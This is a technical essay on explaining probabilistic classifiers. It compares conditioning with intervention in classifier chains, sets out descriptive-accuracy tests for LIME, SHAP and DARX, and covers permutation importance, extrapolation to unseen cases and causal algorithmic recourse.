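If the network is read as a causal model, rain is a result of playing outside, so setting rain to "yes" or "no" leaves the probability of playing outside at 0.61. The chain's own output, however, is 0.036 for a rainy day and 0.912 for a dry one, the same values that conditioning on rain gives in this network. Overwriting the value in the calculation is the same as conditioning on it in the model, because the classifier applies Bayes' theorem against the direction of the arrows. This is a good reason for Albini and colleagues to write the class case as a conditional probability.

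Rago and colleagues define the "influences" in a classifier by reversing the arrows that leave each class, so an arrow from class to feature becomes an influence of the feature on the class. These influences follow the order in which the classifier infers values. The researchers leave classifiers that infer values in other ways to future work.

A chain of logistic regressions or decision trees needs no reversal. Read and colleagues draw the arrows into each class from the inputs to its classifier, so the graph already follows the calculation. However, the order of the classes is often chosen for accuracy or convenience. One of the earliest strategies that Read and colleagues describe is to train many chains in random orders and combine their predictions.

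The order doesn't affect conditioning, but it does affect setting. The rules of probability allow the same joint distribution to be split into factors in any order. Take the original three-class example and suppose that chains in all six orders reproduce its probabilities exactly. Conditioning on c₂ = 1 gives c₃ a probability of 0.84 in every one of them. Setting c₂ to 1 gives

| Order of the chain | Probability that c₃ = 1 |
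|---|---|
| c₁, c₂, c₃ | 0.60 |
| c₂ first | 0.84 |
| c₃ anywhere before c₂ | 0.50 |

If c₃ comes before c₂, overwriting c₂ has no effect on c₃. All six chains make the same predictions, so the differences in how they respond to overwriting reflect only how each chain computes those predictions. Chains trained on real data won't agree this closely, because, as Read and colleagues point out, the order makes no difference only when the chain uses the true probabilities and an exhaustive search.

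### Two meanings of "causal"

"Causal" can refer to the world a classifier models or to the calculation it performs. In the world a medical classifier models, a disease causes its symptoms, and the network's arrows usually point from disease to symptom. In the calculation, the recorded symptoms cause the classifier to output a diagnosis. In the "play outside" network, the arrow from playing to rain only reflects how Rago and colleagues arranged their probability tables, and it matches neither the weather nor the calculation.

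Researchers can seem to contradict each other about whether a model's response to a changed input is causal, because they use the word in different senses. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call this response "inherently association". Their example is a model that predicts more drownings when its figure for ice cream sales is raised, although ice cream doesn't cause drownings. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the changed input as a cause of the output. They avoid the contradiction by giving each feature two variables, one for the true property of the object and one for the number that goes into the algorithm. In the ice cream example, changing the sales figure changes the algorithm's output but not the actual sales or drownings.

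Cheng and colleagues also work out when a response in the model identifies a direct cause in the world. One of their conditions is that no feature is an effect of the outcome. A classifier that infers diseases from symptoms violates this condition, because symptoms are effects of diseases.

Readers of explanations also confuse the two meanings. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read that the system would have predicted a higher salary if, for example, Tom had owned an office plant. Those who read the explanations more strongly recommended actions such as buying a plant, while the prediction alone made no significant difference to people's advice. The explanations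 did not significantly change people's views of how well each factor *predicts* salary, so they seem to have affected beliefs about causes. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect. The explanations were invented, and all of them implied that the factor helped, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real systems.

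### Choosing between them

Conditioning shows how the probabilities change when we learn the value of a class. Suppose c₁, c₂ and c₃ are diagnoses, the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and a laboratory confirms c₂. This result also makes c₁ more likely, and the correct probability for c₃ is 0.84. A doctor who only overwrote c₂ and reran the last classifier would get 0.60, because that calculation doesn't include what the result implies about c₁.

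*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) gives a reason to accept conditioning in explanations too. It distinguishes explaining a belief from explaining a fact. Wet grass is a good explanation of why someone believes it rained last night, but a poor explanation of why it rained. A classifier's output is closer to a belief than to a fact, so an explanation of it can legitimately run from effects back to causes.

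Such an explanation can also pass through a common cause. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, explains the conclusions of a small network about lung disease this way. Bronchitis is evidence that the patient smokes, and smoking raises the probability of lung cancer. Setting the bronchitis variable would leave the probability of cancer unchanged, because bronchitis doesn't cause cancer.

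The network connects bronchitis to shortness of breath both directly and through smoking and cancer. Conditioning on bronchitis combines the two routes in one number, whereas setting it keeps only the direct route. Sevilla's method can list the routes as separate arguments when their effects nearly add up in log-odds, as they do here to within 0.03. The 0.68 in the three-class example splits similarly, into 0.20 through the last classifier's use of c₂ and 0.48 through c₁. Reporting both parts tells the reader more than a single figure from one operation.

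Setting a value is the right way to find out what a classifier does with it. Janzing and colleagues show this with a function of two inputs that always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function returns one input and ignores the other. Learning that the ignored input is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because the other input must also be 1. Setting the ignored input to 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5. A method based on conditioning would therefore attribute influence to an input that the function never uses. The same happens with classes. If c₃ had a probability of 0.8 when c₁ = 1 and 0.2 when c₁ = 0, regardless of c₂, conditioning on c₂ = 1 would still raise c₃'s probability from 0.50 to 0.74.

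Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find this confusion in research on large language models, where researchers often describe correlations as if they were the results of interventions. For example, activity in one layer may accurately predict that a model will refuse a request. That activity may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may drive both, just as c₁ drives both c₂ and c₃. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by replacing the activity and observing the output, but not by predicting refusals more accurately.

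A user who asks "What if the chain had predicted rain?" may want neither operation. The chain never predicts rain for the base-case input, so the user may be asking about a different day. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops this reading for causal models. It keeps every arrow and traces the change back to different starting conditions, so variables before the changed one may differ as well as those after it. For the chain, this means finding an input that leads to a rain prediction. Low pressure and high temperature both do, but they give very different probabilities of playing outside.

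A backtracking answer therefore depends on which alternative cases count as close to the original. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a probability distribution over alternative starting conditions that controls how closely they resemble the actual ones. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that fixing more variables moves the analysis gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it. If the analyst fixes the pressure, only the temperature can account for the rain prediction. With the temperature fixed too, no variable is left to explain the change, and the analyst can get a rain prediction only by overwriting the original prediction.

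## Checking an explanation against the classifier's own responses

Measured responses can also be used to check explanations produced by other methods. Albini and colleagues describe a medical AI system that predicts a patient is at high risk of a disease. The explanation mentions a high value in the patient's blood test, so the patient changes their habits to lower it. If the system would have predicted the same risk with a low value, the explanation has misled the patient, even if the diagnosis is right. Anyone with access to the classifier could have found the error by rerunning it with the blood value set to "low".

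This explanation lacks *descriptive accuracy*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier does. Albini and colleagues defined three formal tests of descriptive accuracy for probabilistic classifiers: naive, dialectical and structural.

### Three tests of descriptive accuracy

Their toy financial chain has four yes-or-no inputs. The first classifier uses three of them to predict a drop in consumer confidence:

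| Currency devaluation | Healthy housing market | Negative news cycle | Probability of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.35 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0.35 |

The second classifier uses this prediction and a company's share price trend to predict a problematic external event:

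| Positive share price trend | Drop predicted | Probability of an event |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 0.35 |

For the input x in which all four answers are "yes", the chain predicts a drop with probability 0.60 and an event with probability 0.60.

An explanation passes the *naive* test if every feature it lists could make some difference. For a class C with predicted value ω, each listed feature X needs at least one input x′ that differs from x only in the value of X and for which

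P(C = ω | x′) ≠ P(C = ω | x).

An explanation of the predicted drop in confidence passes if it lists only the housing market and the news, because changing the housing market raises the probability from 0.60 to 1 and changing the news lowers it to 0.35. An explanation that lists all four inputs fails, because changing the currency leaves the probability at 0.60 and the first classifier doesn't use the share price.

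The *dialectical* test applies to explanations that divide features into positive and negative reasons. It requires, for every x′ that differs from x only in the value of X,

- P(C = ω | x) > P(C = ω | x′) if X is a positive reason;
- P(C = ω | x) < P(C = ω | x′) if X is a negative reason.

This is the strict rule for support and attack, used here to check labels instead of assigning them. The explanation with the news as a positive reason and the housing market as a negative one passes. It fails if the devaluation is added as a positive reason, because the probability is the same without a devaluation. An explanation that passes the dialectical test also passes the naive one.

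The *structural* test needs a list of the direct links in the classifier. Here there are five: from the currency, the housing market and the news to the drop in confidence, and from the share price and the drop to the event. An explanation made up of links R passes if

R ⊆ SD,

where SD is the list of direct links (the "structural description"). An explanation of the event that connects the news to the drop and the drop to the event passes. One that connects the news straight to the event fails. When explanations consist of links, the naive and dialectical tests use the "set" operation, so they can also check the link from the drop to the event.

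The structural test is the most debatable of the three. Albini and colleagues also print the chain as a single table that gives both classes for each of the 16 inputs. The two versions produce identical probabilities, but a link from the news to the event is an error only in the chain. Some researchers instead require that two networks with the same outputs for every input receive the same explanation. Albini and colleagues consider this requirement partly questionable because internal differences can help someone debug a model. A developer repairing the confidence classifier needs to know that it exists, but a loan applicant who only wants to know what would change the decision may not.

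### How LIME and SHAP produce their scores

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods that give each input a positive or negative score. LIME runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. The scores are the weights in that sum. SHAP computes Shapley values. It fixes the features at their present values one at a time, averages over the possible values of those not yet fixed, and records how much each step changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over all the orders in which SHAP could fix the features. (Researchers disagree about how to fill in the unfixed features.)

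Neither method simply changes one input and keeps the rest, so a score need not match the response to that change. Albini and colleagues give the SHAP scores for the predicted event:

| Input | SHAP score | Probability of an event after changing only this input |
|---|---|---|
| Positive share price trend | −0.20 | 1 |
| Currency devaluation | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Healthy housing market | −0.05 | 0.60 |
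| Negative news cycle | 0.25 | 0 |

The scores for the share price and the news have the right signs. The devaluation has a positive score even though changing it leaves the probability at 0.60, and Albini and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP can fail the naive test. (They give this probability as 1 in their text but 0.60 in their table. The proof holds with either value.) The housing market's score fails the test in the same way.

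The score of 0.03 comes from cases other than this one. A devaluation changes the predicted class only when the housing market is unhealthy and the news is not negative. In a third of the orders, SHAP fixes the devaluation before the housing market and the news, so those cases are still part of the average and the devaluation adds about 0.08. In the other orders it adds nothing, so its mean contribution is 0.03. The score makes sense as a summary of the devaluation's role across many inputs, but a user may well read it as a fact about this input.

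A score can even have the opposite sign to the response. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, both "yes", and SHAP treats all four combinations as equally likely. The score for a then works out as

3/8 × (response to a with b at "yes") + 1/8 × (response to a with b at "no"),

where each response is the probability with a at "yes" minus the probability with a at "no". If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.70 when b is "yes", and 0.90 and 0.10 when b is "no", the score is 3/8 × (−0.10) + 1/8 × 0.80 = 0.06. The positive score suggests that a supports the prediction, but changing a to "no" would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.70. A classifier with responses of 0.17 and 0 would have the same score, so the score alone doesn't reveal even the direction of the response.

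In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, these methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that once a user has defined the task concretely, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex scoring methods.

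LIME can also give a small non-zero score to a feature that the classifier never uses, by chance, because it computes its scores from a random sample. Albini and colleagues added spurious features to trained classifiers and showed that LIME gave them non-zero scores. In the "play outside" chain, Rago and colleagues found that LIME gave wind a negative contribution to the rain prediction, although the rain classifier has no wind input.

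### Structural variants and DARX

LIME and SHAP connect inputs directly to outputs, so they are certain to pass the structural test only if the classifier has a direct link from every feature to every class. Naive Bayes has all these links, but most chains don't. To remove this disadvantage, Albini and colleagues built structural variants that apply LIME or SHAP to each classifier in the chain separately. The variants always pass the structural test but can still fail the other two tests. In the financial chain, the structural variant of SHAP gives the devaluation a score of 0.04 for the drop in confidence, although changing the currency alone leaves the probability of a drop at 0.60.

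Albini and colleagues then define their own method, *dialectically accurate relational explanations* (DARX). It applies the strict rule, with the "set" operation, to each of the classifier's direct links. Supports become positive reasons, attacks become negative reasons, and DARX omits all other links. For the financial input, the negative news is a positive reason for the drop in confidence, and the drop is a positive reason for the event. The healthy housing market is a negative reason for the drop, the positive share price trend is a negative reason for the event, and the devaluation is omitted.

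DARX passes all three tests for every classifier. This follows from the definitions alone, because DARX includes a link exactly when the link is in the structural description and meets the dialectical condition.

### How often explanations fail

To find out how common violations are in practice, Albini and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and the structural variants on seven classifiers with 100 samples each. The table gives the average percentage of the reasons in an explanation that violate the naive, structural and dialectical tests, in that order:

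| Data | Type of classifier | SHAP | LIME | Structural SHAP | Structural LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Naive Bayes | 0 / 0 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 17 | Same as SHAP | Same as LIME |
| German | Naive Bayes | 0 / 0 / 55 | 0 / 0 / 50 | Same as SHAP | Same as LIME |
| California | Naive Bayes with links between features | 0 / 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 / 17 | Same as SHAP | Same as LIME |
| Insurance | Chain of Bayesian classifiers | 0 / 67 / 79 | 60 / 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 / 42 | 0 / 0 / 43 |
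| Child | Chain of Bayesian classifiers | 0 / 71 / 75 | 64 / 90 / 91 | 0 / 0 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 21 |
| HELOC | Chain of decision trees | 52 / 100 / 94 | 62 / 100 / 98 | 26 / 0 / 78 | 31 / 0 / 82 |
| Lending Club | Chain of decision trees | 16 / 100 / 94 | 73 / 100 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 52 | 0 / 0 / 58 |

Scoring each link separately removes most of the dialectical violations for Child but leaves many in the tree chains. A decision tree uses only the features on the path a case follows, so many single changes probably have no effect.

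Most violations in the naive Bayes classifiers seem to occur where the strict rule assigns no sign, rather than where the explanation reverses one. In an earlier experiment on the Shuttle data, Rago and colleagues found that the strict rule labels 83.6% of influences as supports or attacks, and that SHAP agrees with it on 83.6% of all influences. SHAP therefore got the sign right wherever the strict rule assigns one. The remaining 16.4%, which matches SHAP's violation rate in the table, are values for which some alternatives raise the probability and others lower it or leave it the same. On the German data, the strict rule labels 51.6% of all influences and LIME agrees with it on 50.1%. SHAP and LIME also have the same dialectical violation rate on the California data (16.75%), which again suggests that violations depend more on the values than on the method.

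Any method that gives every feature a sign will fail the dialectical test on such values. This failure is serious for some users, because a plus sign on a middling value may lead them to expect that any change will make the prediction less likely. Telling them that a value supports the prediction when it counts against it is a worse fault, but the violation rates count both together.

### Agreement with LIME and SHAP

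Rago and colleagues also measured how often their own rules agree with LIME and SHAP about which inputs support or attack which classes. Over nine classifiers, the strict rule agreed with LIME 52% of the time and with SHAP 44% of the time. For the looser rule, which compares the present value with an average over the alternatives, the figures were 74% and 65%. Six of the nine show the range:

| Classifier | Strict rule and LIME | Strict rule and SHAP | Looser rule and LIME | Looser rule and SHAP |
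|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle (naive Bayes) | 82.4% | 83.6% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| German (naive Bayes) | 50.1% | 38.2% | 83.6% | 73.5% |
| COMPAS (naive Bayes) | 65.7% | 20.4% | 98.3% | 54.1% |
| Emotions (chain) | 15.0% | 12.3% | 65.0% | 51.9% |
| Child (chain) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Asia (chain) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

LIME and the looser rule are similar on naive Bayes classifiers because both compare the present value with a mixture of others. Rago and colleagues attribute the sharp drop on chains to LIME and SHAP connecting inputs directly to outputs, whereas their own explanations go through the intermediate classes.

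The low percentages for Child and Asia reflect how the classes in these two networks are connected. They are not evidence that LIME and SHAP are wrong about the links that all the methods can describe. Child has 25 links, of which 64% join two classes, so only nine run from an input to a class. LIME and SHAP can score each of the seven inputs for each of the 13 classes, which makes 91 pairs, so even perfect agreement on the nine direct links would give only 9.9%. In Asia, a small network for lung disease, three of the 12 pairs are direct links, so the highest possible agreement is 25%, which is the figure in the table. In Emotions, by contrast, nearly all the links run from an input to a class. Its agreement with the strict rule is low mostly because that rule labels so few influences.

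Rago and colleagues also counted violations of their monotonicity principle, such as a change to a supporting value that doesn't lower the probability. On Child, the violation rates were 2.5% for LIME, 5.6% for SHAP and 7.1% for their own looser rule. On the German data, they were 20.8%, 19.8% and 18.5%, respectively. Rago and colleagues write that the looser rule has significantly fewer violations than the other two methods on all the naive Bayes classifiers, but for the parole data their table lists 13.3% for that rule and 13.2% for LIME.

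These rates are far below those of Albini and colleagues, who report 91% for LIME on Child and 50% on the German data. The chains for Child differ, but both German classifiers are naive Bayes, so the two papers must also count violations differently. LIME labels every influence in the German classifier and the strict rule labels only 51.6%, so at least 48% of LIME's labels must be violations if a label has to hold for every alternative value. A rate of 20.8% is possible only under a more lenient count, such as checking a sample of the possible changes. The violation rates in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

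For one baby in the Child data, the classifier predicts the heart defect TGA with a probability of 87.9%. SHAP lists the baby's age as a reason for the diagnosis, but Rago and colleagues found that changing the age to one that SHAP no longer counts as a reason does not make TGA less likely. The strict rule avoids this kind of violation and also needs far fewer predictions than LIME.

### A test that one method cannot fail

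DARX cannot violate the dialectical test, because the test checks each label against the classifier's responses to single changes, and DARX assigns its labels from those same responses. Its perfect record is therefore not independent evidence that it explains classifiers well, and running it on more classifiers would not change that. LIME and SHAP could have passed, so their violation rates are informative, but comparing those rates with DARX's does not show which method explains classifiers better. Albini and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They present DARX as a proof that an explanation can satisfy all three tests, and write that they do not mean to advance the state of the art in explaining Bayesian networks.

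An analyst could also pass all three tests by taking a SHAP explanation of a naive Bayes classifier, checking each feature by changing its value, and deleting every feature that fails. Even an empty explanation passes, because the tests apply only to what an explanation includes. A fair comparison would also have to count what each method leaves out, and the strict rule leaves out a lot when variables have many values.

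A DARX label can be misleading about the link it describes. In the artificial chain where y has log-odds of −1 − x + 3c, when x and c are both 1, x supports y if the chain recomputes c but attacks y if c is held fixed. The "set" operation recomputes c, so DARX marks the direct link from x to y as a positive reason, although that link has a coefficient of −1. The explanation still passes all three tests because the dialectical test uses the same operation.

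So the tests themselves need some outside support, which Albini and colleagues look for in what people expect from an explanation. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 40 who passed the attention checks. The questions used the Shuttle classifier, which recommends a control mode from six features such as wind strength and sky condition. Each of the six questions showed the probability of the recommended mode and a DARX explanation as a graph, with green arrows marked "+" for positive reasons and red arrows marked "−" for negative ones. Participants predicted whether adding another arrow would increase the probability, decrease it or leave it the same, or they could answer that they didn't know.

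Most answers matched the hypothesis that a positive reason raises the probability and a negative one lowers it, and the difference from random answers was highly significant. This helps answer the circularity objection, because if people read a plus sign as "this makes the prediction more likely", an explanation whose plus signs mean something else will mislead them, whichever method produced it.

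The reply shows little more than that. Participants saw only DARX explanations, so the study can't show that they understand DARX better than SHAP, and people would probably read SHAP's plus signs the same way. The colours and symbols also made the expected answer easy to guess. More importantly, the question was about adding a reason, whereas the dialectical test replaces a value with every alternative. In a naive Bayes classifier, learning a middling value can raise the probability of a prediction even though one of the alternatives would raise it more. The answers therefore fit both the looser rule and the strict one.

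Albini and colleagues add that participants who answered more consistently agreed with the hypothesis more often. Much of this trend would appear even if all participants were equally good at the task. Consistency here is the number of a participant's six answers that followed the same pattern, whether or not it was the expected one. Suppose everyone gave the expected answer 70% of the time, independently for each question. Participants with four answers of one kind would then agree with the hypothesis 61% of the time on average, and those with six would agree 99% of the time.

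### Tests with a known answer

Another way to reduce the circularity is to explain a classifier whose workings are already known. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues did this in 2025 with their networks trained on logical formulas, where each input's exact responsibility follows from the formula. Their own tool, B-ReX, won, but this result has the same weakness as DARX's perfect record. B-ReX only estimates responsibility, though, so it could have estimated it badly.

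They also repeated an older test by other researchers, which is more informative about B-ReX because it uses a different standard. An input is relevant in this test if it decides the value of the part of the formula that directly contains it. The score is the share of cases in which a method's top-ranked inputs are exactly the relevant ones:

| Formula | B-ReX | Shapley values | Saliency | DeepLift |
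|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0.992 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.958 |
| "Or" | 0.986 | 0.878 | 0.742 | 0.806 |
| "Exclusive or" | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.684 | 0.826 |
| Two "exclusive or" pairs joined by "and" | 0.638 | 0.536 | 0.774 | 0.734 |

Saliency and DeepLift work backwards through the network instead of altering its inputs. B-ReX still does best on the three simpler formulas, which is better evidence for it than its results on its own measure. But Saliency and DeepLift both do better on the last formula. So the choice of measure can change which method does best. Albini and colleagues cite a similar result for text classifiers, in which the best method on one of six faithfulness measures could be the worst on another.

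Shapley values do worst when the direction of an input's effect depends on the other inputs. For ten-variable formulas containing only "and" and "or", their average divergence from the exact responsibilities was 0.175. It rose to 0.269 when the formulas could also contain "not" and "exclusive or". In an "exclusive or", changing one input from false to true makes the output true if the other input is false, and false if the other is true. Averaging over both cases hides this effect, but changing one input while holding the other fixed shows it. The evidence is limited to ten random formulas of each size. Also, the inputs of a logical formula can take any combination of values, while the features in real data often can't.

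## What is assumed when the other inputs stay fixed

Changing one input while keeping the rest fixed can produce a case that could never occur. Suppose a medical classifier has inputs for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values among the patients marks some of the men as pregnant. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses this example to warn against this kind of test. The classifier still returns a probability for a pregnant man, but its training data contained no such cases.

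Even when the changed case is realistic, it may not show what would happen if someone acted on the explanation. A loan applicant whose salary rises will probably save more too, so the classifier's response to salary with savings held fixed doesn't predict the lender's next decision.

### Combinations absent from the training data

The list of cases behind the "play outside" chain contains all 18 possible inputs, so changing an input never produces an unseen combination. Fixing rain as well can produce an unseen combination of temperature and rain. Every hot day in the list is rainy, but to measure the direct response to temperature, the analyst gives the play classifier a high temperature and no rain. The classifier calculates the resulting probability, 0.131, by multiplying separate table entries. One of these, the 0.02 for high temperature given play, comes entirely from the 0.1 added to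 each count. Adding 0.01 instead would lower the classifier's probability from 0.131 to about 0.02. The list contains no hot, dry day to check either probability against.

Flexible classifiers fill such gaps in ways that are harder to predict. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome equal to one input, x₁, plus a little noise. A second input, x₂, had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on the outcome. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 cases. The forest's predictions followed x₁ where there were data, but they also depended on x₂ where one input was high and the other low.

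This happens because each tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training cases. In the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, these may be cases where both inputs are high or cases where both are low. The cases included vary from tree to tree, so the forest's average prediction falls in between. Lowering x₂ while x₁ stays high therefore lowers the forest's prediction, although the outcome doesn't depend on x₂.

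Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of the same kind and found that the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. A response measured away from the data may therefore be specific to one training run.

These errors can change which inputs seem important. In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used ten inputs with known effects and ranked them by permutation importance, the loss of accuracy from shuffling an input. The first five inputs had equal effects, but when the first two had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. Linear regression ranked the inputs correctly because the true relationship was linear, so the fitted model stayed accurate outside the data. The problem requires both correlated inputs and a flexible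 model, which is a very common combination.

Hooker and Mentch call these results misleading because they compare them with the process that generated the data. The response to x₂ accurately describes the forest, and it could matter in practice, for example if an applicant lies about one figure on a form and creates a combination that honest applicants never have. But someone who reads that x₂ is "important" will assume this applies to ordinary cases. An analyst can prevent this by checking how many training cases resemble the changed one, and saying so if there are none.

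### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep the other inputs fixed at all. Take again a function that returns one input and ignores the other, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, but now with inputs that have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and a correlation of 0.9. Setting x₂ to 2 changes nothing. Conditioning on x₂ = 2 makes a high x₁ likely. For normal variables like these, the expected value of x₁ is the correlation times the observed value of x₂, so the expected output moves from 0 to

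0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Shapley values differ in the same way. Suppose both inputs are 2, so the output is 2. If absent inputs vary with the known ones as they do in the data, learning x₂ first raises the expected output by 1.8, and learning it after x₁ adds nothing. x₂ therefore gets the average, 0.9, and x₁ gets the remaining 1.1. If absent inputs vary independently of the known ones, x₁ gets the full 2 and x₂ gets nothing.

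Janzing and colleagues argue that only the second answer explains the algorithm. They note that SHAP's original theory uses conditioning, but because conditioning is hard to compute, the software approximates it by drawing the absent inputs independently. In their view, this approximation is the correct method, and researchers who tried to bring it closer to the theory made SHAP worse.

Their experiments support independent draws less strongly than their argument does. They trained linear models on smartphone sensor data and found that independent draws gave more accurate scores. But they defined the correct score as an input's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the score that independent draws give for a linear model. Someone who prefers conditioning would reject that definition.

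Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether to fix the other inputs depends on the purpose. They favor fixing them when, for example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model based its decision on. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, once ignoring correlations between features and once conditioning on them, and then set up to ten features to their averages in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the ranking that ignored correlations, because conditioning gives some of the credit to features that the model barely uses or doesn't use at all. This result was almost guaranteed, since ignoring correlations in a linear model means scoring each feature by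 the effect of setting it to its average. The ranking that ignores correlations is still the right one for anyone who wants to know which recorded values the model responds to.

Chen and colleagues support conditioning with the example of a search for genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If the analyst fixes the other inputs, the dropped genes get no credit, even if they are the ones that matter. Conditioning spreads the credit across the group, and it recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests needs to find the ones that affect the disease, whether or not the lasso kept them.

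However, Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by fitting an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes, and then fixing the other inputs as usual. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model may be better than changing the explanation method.

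### Choosing a realistic replacement

An analyst can avoid impossible cases by keeping the other inputs fixed and replacing the tested input only with values that occur alongside them. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, if x₂ is 2, the analyst draws a new x₁ from a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44. Nearly all the resulting pairs look like real cases. The classifier doesn't use x₂, so replacing x₂ in the same way still gives a response of zero, whereas conditioning on x₂ does not.

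Realistic draws have a drawback: they can make an input the function uses look unimportant. Replacing x₁ with a free draw changes the output by an average squared amount of 2. With realistic draws, the figure is 2 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.38, although the output still equals x₁. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, the only realistic draw would be the current value of x₁, so the response would be zero.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) derive what permutation importance measures in general for a perfect predictor and squared errors. It is zero exactly when the model doesn't depend on the input if shuffling is free, but measures the information that the input adds to the others if shuffling is realistic. They write that all non-trivial permutation measures, including SHAP, are still affected by extrapolation, and that shuffled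 data may contain unrealistic cases, such as retired children.

One way to avoid unrealistic combinations of feature values is to convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, predict the tested feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors between cases, and convert the results back. The new values always stay within the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the originals if the features' dependence has the form found in jointly normal variables, a condition real data may not meet. For features with only a few values, such as low, medium and high, it is simpler to skip any value that never occurs with the other features' present values.

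Retraining the model without the feature also avoids impossible cases, but it doesn't measure how much the original model relies on that feature. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. The low rank means that the other inputs could largely replace temperature, though the original forest may still have relied on it heavily.

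### What a higher salary changes

A realistic input is not enough if the applicant wants to know what to do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate this with a lender that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives a total of $200,000. If savings stay fixed, the salary has to rise by $25,000, or a third. But suppose that people's savings depend on their salary:

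savings = 0.3 × salary + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects how much this person has saved. To predict the effect of a higher salary, Karimi and colleagues first work out u from the applicant's actual figures, which gives 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. They then set the new salary and recompute the savings with the same u. A rise of d adds d directly and 5 × 0.3d through savings, so the total increases by 2.5d. A rise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings the salary to $85,000 and the savings to $28,000.

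Adjusting one input after changing the other resembles recomputing rain after a change in temperature, but here the link between the two is outside the classifier. The lender's formula only adds two numbers, so rerunning it won't show that one depends on the other. Showing that requires a causal model of the applicant's finances.

Holding savings fixed makes the advice here needlessly demanding, and in other cases the advice may fail altogether. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a higher rice yield. A classifier might recommend a field at a higher altitude, but each additional 100 metres lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which could cancel the benefit. They prove that, in general, changing the recommended features alone leads to the recommended case only if those features don't affect any others.

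Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on German credit records, using a graph in which gender and age affect the amount of credit, and the amount affects the repayment period. The classifier rated a 32-year-old man as a risky customer. A search that ignored the causal links produced the advice to wait six years. Their method produced the advice to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. This took 42% less effort by their measure. Across 50 people, the advice that ignored causal links required on average 39% more effort for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

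The direction of that difference was guaranteed, because the method searches for the action that takes the least effort under its own causal model, and the options include the older advice whenever it works. The size of the difference depends on equations that Karimi and colleagues estimated by linear regression on a graph they assumed. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known.

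The salary example is sensitive to this too. If savings grow by a fraction k of any rise in salary, the necessary rise is

25,000 / (1 + 5k).

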